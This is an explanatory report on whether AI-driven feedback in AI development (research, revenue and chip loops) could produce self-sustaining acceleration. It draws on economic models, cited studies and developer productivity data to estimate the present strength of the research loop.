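# Recursive self-improvement in AI: one feedback path or many, and the evidence that tells them apart

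## What is the dispute about one feedback path or many?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. The idea goes back to the 1960s. It became a practical matter in 2025 and 2026, when some of the companies that train the largest models began handing much of their own programming to those models. Few people in the field deny that some feedback of this kind exists. They disagree about whether it runs mainly through research, with AI doing the work of AI researchers, or also through sales, data and chip-making. They also disagree about whether the benefit goes to a single developer or to several competing developers. People often answer these two separate questions together.

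### Two loops from one model

The research route is easiest to see at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Suppose an engineer there asks Claude to write and run a batch of experiments on small models, and one experiment turns up a training method that reaches the same quality with fewer chips. Anthropic uses the method for its next full-size model, which is more capable than it otherwise would have been, and the engineer gives that model the next batch of experiments. This research loop still involves people at several points, and Anthropic reports that human review of all the new code has become a bottleneck.

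The developer also sells the same model and spends the subscription revenue on renting more chips. The next model trains on those chips and can do more than the last, so more customers find it worth paying for. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes this process at the company in *The work now within reach*: "revenue from growing use funds the next generation of research and infrastructure". OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) adds feedback from real-world use, which a developer can turn into training data. The money and data together make up the deployment loop.

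This loop is not yet fully closed, although companies that need capital have good reason to present it as closed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that outside investors still finance most of what the large developers spend, so part of the loop depends on what investors expect customers to pay later. A hardware loop is also possible, in which AI helps to design or manufacture better chips and those chips supply more computing power for AI.

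### What the loops deliver

The research loop improves algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power ("compute") a developer needs to train a model to a given level. Efficiency doubles when the compute needed halves. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, reaching the level of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 took about 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, so efficiency doubled roughly every nine months.

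The deployment loop adds compute. In the simplest models, more compute and more efficient methods are interchangeable, so a method that halves the compute required has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a released model. Experimental compute goes into earlier trials that test which ideas work. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or for the developer's own research agents. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of released models. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI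 Chip Users explorer* (2026).

So the two loops compete for the same chips. Using a chip to serve customers today earns money to buy more chips later, while using it to run experiments may let every later chip do more useful work.

### How strong is strong enough?

Whether a feedback loop speeds up progress depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Economists express this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. For example, if AI that is 1% more capable yields 0.5% more algorithmic progress per month, the elasticity is 0.5. The strength of a whole loop is the product of the elasticities along it. When several loops feed the same quantity, their combined strength is the sum of their individual strengths.

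Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three regimes by the total, holding outside inputs such as the number of human researchers constant. If algorithmic efficiency is growing at 60% a year, for example, the regimes differ in how fast it will grow once it has doubled.

- With a total of 0.5, improvements arrive about 1.4 times as fast as before, but the level they add to is twice as high, so growth drops to about 42% a year. Progress continues and keeps slowing.
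- With a total of exactly 1, improvements arrive twice as fast and growth stays at 60%.
- With a total of 1.5, improvements arrive about 2.8 times as fast and growth rises to about 85%. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

Progress can stay steady even when the total is below 1, because developers have been adding researchers and chips every year, and those additions can sustain growth that the loop could not sustain alone. Steady progress is therefore weak evidence of how strong the loop is. A total above 1 may also be temporary, because elasticities change. If AI is good at improving one part of the training process but useless at another, growth speeds up only until the other part becomes the bottleneck.

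The number of loops matters because their contributions add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a research loop contributes 0.7 and would die out by itself, but a deployment loop contributes another 0.4, which takes the total past 1. Someone who measured only the research loop would wrongly rule out acceleration. They might still be right about the next year or two, since Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to run more slowly.

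### The step that Good skipped

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Good's conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise about diminishing returns. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, and each later improvement is half the one before. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good says, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

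Diminishing returns of this sort are the normal case. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, according to the economic research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate, and steady growth has required ever more research effort. This record doesn't refute Good, though. A better tractor does no research on tractors. More capable AI can do research on AI, which adds a loop that most earlier industries lacked in any comparable form, and the open question is whether that extra loop is strong enough to overcome the usual decline. (The full condition for the research loop has several more terms.)

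### Three meanings of one phrase

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean at least three different things, which blurs these distinctions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates what advanced AI systems can do, published a note by two of the economists that explains who means what. Some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities into the improvement of models. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

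Whether recursive self-improvement has started depends on the definition. By the loosest definition, it began years ago. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun observes that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. By the strictest definition, it has not happened, and Anthropic says this is true of its own work. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic contrasting a "maximalist" version, in which a system can design its successor autonomously, with a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI companies compounds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that they use the same terms for fundamentally different ambitions.

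This has practical consequences. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, warns that fear of uncontrolled self-improvement could lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a sickness.

Full automation and acceleration can also occur without each other. A company could automate every research job and still see progress slow if ideas became harder to find quickly enough. Progress could also accelerate while people still chose the research directions. For reasons like these, the METR note stops using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and focuses instead on how strong the feedback is, which seems the right choice. From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" only in its loosest sense, to mean any feedback from AI into AI development, and calls the stronger claim "self-sustaining acceleration".

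The word "self" is also ambiguous, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what precisely it refers to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the idea, wrote about a single program that improves itself, whereas the economist Robin Hanson wrote about a whole world economy doubling in a week to a month. Today the "self" that improves is a company with staff, chips and paying customers, or perhaps an industry of such companies.

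### Two questions, four combinations

The number of feedback paths producing the gains does not determine how many developers receive them. A single research loop could benefit one developer or many, and so could several loops.

| | One developer gains most | Several developers gain |
|---|---|---|
| **One channel** | A leader automates its research and keeps the resulting methods to itself | A leader pays for the experiments and rivals copy what worked |
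| **Several channels** | One firm's research, sales and user data all feed its own next model | Rivals each have their own researchers, customers and chips |

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a fictional scenario from 2025, illustrates how a single feedback path might favour a single firm. The leading company uses most of its compute internally, with about 35% going to experiments run by AI researchers and another 20% to generating synthetic training data. A smaller share goes to serving customers. These figures are projections, and the leader stays ahead on research alone only if its methods stay secret.

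If a leading developer uses nine-tenths of its research compute to find out what works, a follower that learns the results can avoid using much of that compute. Denain and Wu list several ways to learn them: reading publications, hearing rumours, reverse-engineering a model from its behaviour, and training on data that the leader's model generates (distillation). Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation.

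If copying saves followers a lot of experiments, their final training runs should take a larger share of research compute than the leaders' do. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax but only 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese followers, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without one family of models, although that adjustment understates the true share. Three companies are too few to settle how much copying saves, but the argument here requires only that one firm's research can improve another firm's models.

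Several channels can favour the same firm. OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, from advertising and commerce, and from developers who build on its models, according to Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending*. Use of its products also brings in feedback and shows where demand is heading. Friar, the CFO, concludes that the combination supports OpenAI's "ability to lead through successive generations of AI". In her account, each extra loop widens the lead. But any rival with researchers and paying customers could make the same case.

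Epoch AI estimates that, among rival developers at the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates are uncertain enough that either OpenAI or Google DeepMind may have been ahead. DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing capacity they use. SpaceX now leases part of its capacity to two of its rivals, Anthropic and Google.

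## When can AI research speed itself up without outside help?

If a developer stopped buying chips and hiring researchers, any further progress would have to come from better algorithms. That progress could keep accelerating only if the research loop were strong enough. Most attempts to estimate the loop's strength start from an equation for the growth of ideas that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

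### Jones's equation

Applied to AI, the equation gives the amount by which algorithmic efficiency improves each month:

monthly improvement = constant × researchers^λ × efficiency^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.6, twice as many researchers make about 1.5 times the progress.

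The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size could raise efficiency by the same percentage every month forever. With β at 0.4, if the same team needs 12 months for the first doubling of efficiency, it needs about 16 for the second and 21 for the third.

A growing team can offset this. With these values, steady growth requires the number of researchers to grow β/λ, or two-thirds, as fast as efficiency. Much of the empirical argument uses this relation to estimate λ/β from past growth. If growth has been steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so there is no need to measure either exponent separately.

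### Replacing the researchers

If AI does all the research, better algorithms let more copies of an AI researcher run on the same chips, so the number of researchers becomes compute multiplied by efficiency. Efficiency then appears in the equation twice, as the stock of past ideas and as the size of the workforce. With compute fixed, the two exponents add up to 1+λ−β.

Progress accelerates if this total is above 1, or equivalently if λ is greater than β. In this example, λ is still 0.6 and the first doubling again takes 12 months.

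- With β at 0.4 the exponent is 1.2. The second doubling takes 10.4 months, the third 9.1 and the tenth about 3.4.
- With β at 0.8 the exponent is 0.8. The second doubling takes 13.8 months, the third 15.8 and the tenth about 42.

AI does all the research in both cases. The cases differ in whether the workforce grows fast enough to make up for the ideas it uses up.

The model is crude in two opposite ways. It describes a growing number of researchers whose ability stays the same, which the philosopher Toby Ord would call an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats it as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on making itself cleverer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the model lets quantity substitute for quality without limit. It implies that enough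 first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

### The three-factor condition

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to count AI researchers at all. In their version the research loop sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

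The return to research is Jones's λ/β, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. The other two terms are elasticities. One is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and the other is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

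In the fully automated model above, 1% more efficiency means exactly 1% more researchers, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to λ/β > 1. The condition is harder to meet while people and experiments still account for much of the research. Suppose the return to research, λ/β, is 1.5, and a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 1% more capable but adds only 0.5% to research effort. The product is then 0.75, so growth slows even though λ is well above β. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the rough data available that the product is currently below 1 and probably rising.

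In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Burtsev, a researcher at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, applies essentially the same test one development cycle at a time. He uses a "reproduction number", a term from epidemiology, where a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. Here the number is the boost that better AI gives to later research, counting only the part that survives testing, integration and training into the next system, divided by the rate at which research is getting harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one further round the loop if the number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1.

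In the simplest form of his model, extra money or compute speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A developer can therefore progress very fast while the reproduction number is below 1, or pass 1 without anyone noticing. The length of a development cycle limits how fast improvements amplify. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, an improvement can multiply at most about 2.25-fold in a year, however much compute the developer has.

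### Faster than exponential, but short of infinite

In the example with an exponent of 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. The curve rises towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, which is the mathematical meaning of "singularity". Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and he shows that the asymptote depends on modelling choices that are easy to miss.

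One of them is the use of a power of efficiency. Call the level of AI *A*, and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is now log *A*, which keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential, but *A* still doesn't become infinite in finite time. Over equal stretches of time, *A* might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Ord suggests that such a law could arise if weak spillovers between AI researchers made each one's productivity rise with the logarithm of the number of its colleagues. He admits that this would require a narrow set of conditions, and that any strong tendency for ideas to get harder to find would rule it out.

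His other, stronger point is that a differential equation lets every improvement feed back immediately, whereas a real loop takes time because someone or something has to design, train and test the next system. If one trip around the loop takes at least a month, a year contains at most 12 trips. Each trip adds a finite amount, however large, so *A* is still finite at the end of the year.

An asymptote requires infinitely many trips in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and fast enough that the total stays finite. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If the times shrink fast enough, there is an asymptote even when every trip adds the same fixed amount. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985, in which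 AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the machines are faster, the one after takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a tiny part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Better pretraining (the long initial stage of training) takes months. In the path he finds plausible, growth is exponential at human speed at first, then faster than exponential while AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally flattens as *A* nears some ceiling.

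This is little comfort to anyone worried about safety, because a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver ten years of progress every year without creating an asymptote or changing the shape of the curve. Ord's argument also weakens the evidence from measurements on both sides of the dispute, because whether progress reaches an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the loop. An elasticity above 1 measured over two years is some evidence for an explosion but can't establish one, and an elasticity below 1 can't rule one out.

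### The case for a software-only explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give the fullest argument that the research loop could accelerate by itself. They imagine an AI system that can do everything a remote employee at a leading AI company does, and assume the stock of chips stays fixed. Soon after such a system exists, they argue, its owner could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and progress would jump. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on λ/β, which they estimate by comparing historical growth in software efficiency with growth in the research workforce.

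Eth and Davidson's evidence on efficiency comes from several fields. In image recognition, OpenAI found that the compute needed to run a system of a given quality fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, the first fully automated system could lead to far more capable ones within months on the same chips. Ordinary improvements that feed back into research would be enough, without a sudden leap. Assuming a fixed supply of chips makes the test stricter, since developers would in reality keep buying more.

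Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of human researchers, which is the weak point of their method. Those researchers also had rapidly growing amounts of compute for experiments. If much of the progress came from the compute, research effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and the true return to research is lower than their method suggests.

They also start from full automation, so they don't describe the stage before it. Tadepalli models that stage by dividing research into many tasks, each of which AI either can or cannot do. Capability determines how many tasks AI can do, and efficiency determines how much work it gets through on them. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. By his formula, AI that can do half the tasks can raise research output about sixfold at most, even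 with unlimited AI labour, while AI that can do 90% of them could raise it several hundredfold. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and do less on each.

Tadepalli scores the returns to capability and efficiency so that both must exceed 1 for an explosion. He estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide margins of error, and finds an explosion in 49% of his simulations. This result covers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking. His model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

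### Chips for experiments

Eth and Davidson themselves discuss the shortage of chips for testing ideas. A million automated researchers may have a million ideas to test, but the supply of chips doesn't grow with the number of researchers.

How much this matters depends on how well careful design and selection of experiments can make up for running fewer of them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out two cases. If labour and compute are substitutes in this way, the condition stays roughly as above, with λ greater than β. If they are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, research effort has a ceiling that more AI labour cannot raise. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as they accumulate, in which case human researchers could have started one without AI.

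Whitfill and Wu tried to tell the cases apart from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that time. If the two are good substitutes, developers should have shifted strongly towards compute, and they did. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where any value above 1 means that compute and researchers are substitutes.

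They then changed one assumption. A realistic test of a new method grows as models grow, so progress may depend on how many experiments near the size of the largest models a developer can afford. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. With experiments counted this way, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

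The paper leaves open which estimate is right. It has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. It also lacks direct figures for experimental compute, so it assumes that this was always one-third of training compute, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different ratio would not distort the estimates if it were constant. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one based on large experiments.

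Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. This holds if experiments stay the same size, but Whitfill and Wu observe that the same algorithms also raise the effective size of the largest model, so the number of experiments possible at that size doesn't change. Researchers already get around this by running small experiments and extrapolating, but that doesn't change the conclusion if their skill at extrapolating stays the same. The feedback loop can overcome this limit only if AI keeps getting better at learning from small experiments. Whether it will seems to me the crux, and data from years when AI did almost none of the research can't settle it.

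### Many researchers at once

Time, like chips, limits research. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make about 4,000 times the progress, and the equation allows any speed if the workforce is large enough. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He writes that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence.

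*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds to the model a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once. Raising that limit takes better tools for dividing and recombining work, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce, Jones's result still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion comes more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

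Eth and Davidson report that efficiency grew faster than research effort. This no longer establishes an explosion on fixed inputs, although slower growth in efficiency than in effort would still count against one.

Trammell acknowledges that AI researchers have advantages over human ones here. New copies start with everything their predecessors knew, and they can share code and results without years of training. He expects a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together, but there would still be a limit. At present, the copies also think too much alike. He suggests that quantum mechanics may have advanced faster with Einstein and Bohr disagreeing than it would have with 100 copies of Einstein.

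The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert accepts in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is becoming central to its own development, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential. He argues that one researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but few people could think up 300 useful tasks a day. He expects the models to run into the same problem soon.

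Lambert's other main objection is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He recalls the excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about "AutoML", software that searched for better model designs automatically, and says it never changed his job. He also mentions company politics over who gets the chips, but thinks this slows research only slightly.

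Losses to friction don't necessarily stop AI research from speeding itself up, since a loop with a strength of 2 that loses 30% still has a strength of 1.4. Lambert's argument requires the losses to grow as developers add agents and compute. He claims that they do, but he supports this with experience and analogy, not measurements. His experience is better evidence about the next few years than about systems that can set their own research agenda.

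### Gains that need larger models

A fixed stock of chips may also limit the gains from better algorithms, because some methods save little compute until the training run is very large. In work that Cunningham and colleagues review, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress in pretraining had been about 2.5 times a year for large models and 1.5 times for small ones.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In this case, automated researchers could keep discovering more efficient methods without increasing capability until the developer buys more chips.

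The historical case for an explosion relies on efficiency gains made while compute was growing quickly. Those gains might have been much smaller if compute had stayed fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reply. Developers were about to train larger models, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale and little reason to look for others. AI researchers confined to a fixed stock of chips would look for other methods, as university laboratories with small budgets already do. We can't learn from the historical record how much they would find, because no leading developer has had to look for such methods.

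### Growth spurts

A loop that passes the test today may fail it later, once further progress depends on a part of training that AI can't improve. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of a training run and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it a hundred times cheaper cuts it by 49.5%. Because the other step still costs the same, efficiency can never double, however much AI improves the step it can change.

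Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that stalls in this way a growth spurt. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips uses 50% of their capacity, better code can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

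A stall may not be permanent, because AI might learn to work on the neglected part, or happen to find a method in its narrow field that is useful everywhere, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples. Burtsev describes a similar pattern on a larger scale, in which a new paradigm creates new opportunities, the reproduction number rises above 1, and it falls back as those opportunities run out. A series of such episodes could advance AI a great deal even if none of them sustained itself. Each episode, while it lasted, would be very hard to distinguish from the beginning of the explosion that Eth and Davidson describe.

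## How strong is the research loop today?

By the best public calculation, the research loop has a little over half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though this estimate depends on several uncertain numbers, one of them from an opinion survey. More recent evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI has already roughly doubled the company's rate of progress. Both findings can be true, because a loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still make progress much faster.

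### Numbers for the three factors

Cunningham and colleagues put rough values into their three-factor condition. They set the first factor, the return to research, at about 1. They base this on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and they assume that research effort does too, since staff and chips have both grown at about that pace.

The second factor is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, so estimating it requires a unit of capability. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Each doubling of training compute adds about the same number of points, so the index behaves like a logarithm. To express growth in percentages, they define capability as e^ECI, so one extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. Comparing models' scores with their training compute then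 gives an elasticity of about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Another definition of capability would change the second and third factors in opposite directions and leave their product unchanged.

We can check these values against the index. If efficiency triples each year and training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, as it has since 2010, scores should rise by 16 to 18 points a year. Epoch AI has measured a rise of 14 to 15 points a year for the best models since 2024. The record rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

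Nobody has measured the third factor, how much research effort increases with capability. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, the loop sustains its own acceleration if each ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would exceed this threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

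To guess at the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues turn to a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 in the system card (the safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview. Engineers there reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

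ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point

and multiplying the three factors gives

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

The loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to reach 1.

### Probably too high, and probably rising

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Staff surveys of this kind have a poor record. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. The fourfold calculation also combines the uplift engineers reported for one model with a different model's ECI score.

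A larger problem is that engineers' work is only part of research effort. By one estimate, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing large models, and chips made up most of the rest. If human work counts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive multiplies the total by only about 1.6. The strength of the loop then falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

Other estimates are also lower. In a survey for a May 2026 METR report, technical workers put their productivity gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that gives a strength of 0.14 to 0.28, before any allowance for the cost of chips. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. The allowance for chips is enough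 to account for most of the gap between his estimate and 0.56.

The main reason to think the value is rising is that the 9% is an average. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points multiplied research effort by 1.2 and the last eight multiplied it by 3.4. The total would still be about fourfold, but each of the last eight points would have added about 15%, which is the threshold.

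The estimate of the return to research could also be wrong. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold a year for pretraining alone to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a model. At tenfold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the strength of the loop is about 1.2, which reverses the conclusion. The index's steady rise is a reason to doubt the tenfold estimate. Efficiency gains that large, on top of the growth in training compute, should have raised scores by about 25 points a year, but they rose by about 15.

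The third factor can also be estimated without surveys. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input shows how much the results depend on that input. For AI researchers, this is the share spent on inference compute for research. Data from 2023 on the trade-off between larger models and more computation per answer imply that one ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI researcher. To reach the threshold, a developer would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, and at the 15% figure slightly more than all of it. No developer publishes this share, and the trade-off data predate coding agents in their present form. Still, the calculation shows how far spending would have to shift if an ECI point is worth no more now than it was in 2023.

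### What the developers count

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how much of their research is now done by AI. All have risen quickly, but none directly measures the third factor.

| Measure | Figure and date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" while people supervise | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |
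| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Takes no account of who chose the task or how much it mattered |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | Longer code is not necessarily more useful |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached this goal | OpenAI set the standard and did the measuring |
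| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference | Up a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026 | Measures what goes in, not what comes out |

The first measure is the most relevant, because leading a piece of research involves more than writing its code. But Claude's share of the work doesn't tell us how much faster research is going. Claude could lead 26% of the research because it took over work that people used to do, in which case total research might hardly have grown. Or Anthropic might now run many cheap projects that nobody would have bothered with before, in which case the total might have grown a lot.

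OpenAI defines its research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The hundredfold growth started from a share of at most 1%. It is still good evidence that OpenAI considers the work worth the chips, which could have run experiments or served customers instead. In the calibration, though, the growth is partly evidence against a strong research loop. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research effort must now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up by as much, the return to research is below 1.

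METR interprets the eightfold rise in merged code more favourably. In a note titled *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, it argues that researchers' productivity has risen substantially, though by far less than eightfold.

### From code to capability

A large speedup in coding leads to a much smaller speedup in capability growth. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a researcher's week and AI makes it eight times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the researcher gets through about 1.5 times as much work. If researchers account for a third of research effort and chips for the rest, total effort rises by about 15%, and algorithms improve at most 15% faster. More than half of the yearly rise in ECI comes from larger training runs, which faster coding doesn't affect, so capability grows only about 6% faster.

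The 40% is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that AI only speeds up coding. The result would be very different if AI also chose better experiments, because that would save computing power as well as time. The evidence on whether AI does this is mixed.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A repeat on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, but this is one of the few tests in which people outside the AI companies judged a complete piece of research, and the agents failed at parts of the work that a count of merged code doesn't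 measure.

Anthropic has compared Claude with its own researchers on single decisions about what to do next in a project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In the system cards they review, recent models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. An agent can be better than a person at most steps of a project and still not finish it well, because one bad judgement early on can spoil everything after it.

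Capability may also improve unevenly. AI that is good at optimising code and raising benchmark scores could speed up that kind of progress, while performance on tasks whose results are harder to check improves more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would show up on an index of benchmarks well before it showed up in the economy.

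### Anthropic's doubling

Until the autumn of 2026, there seemed to be a strong case that AI was progressing at its usual rate. ECI scores had followed a nearly straight line for two years, while developers' measures of automation rose sharply. Naam argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, that keeping up the pace took exponentially more resources, and that OpenAI's own data showed how weak the loop was. He read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. He conceded that he might be wrong, because forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

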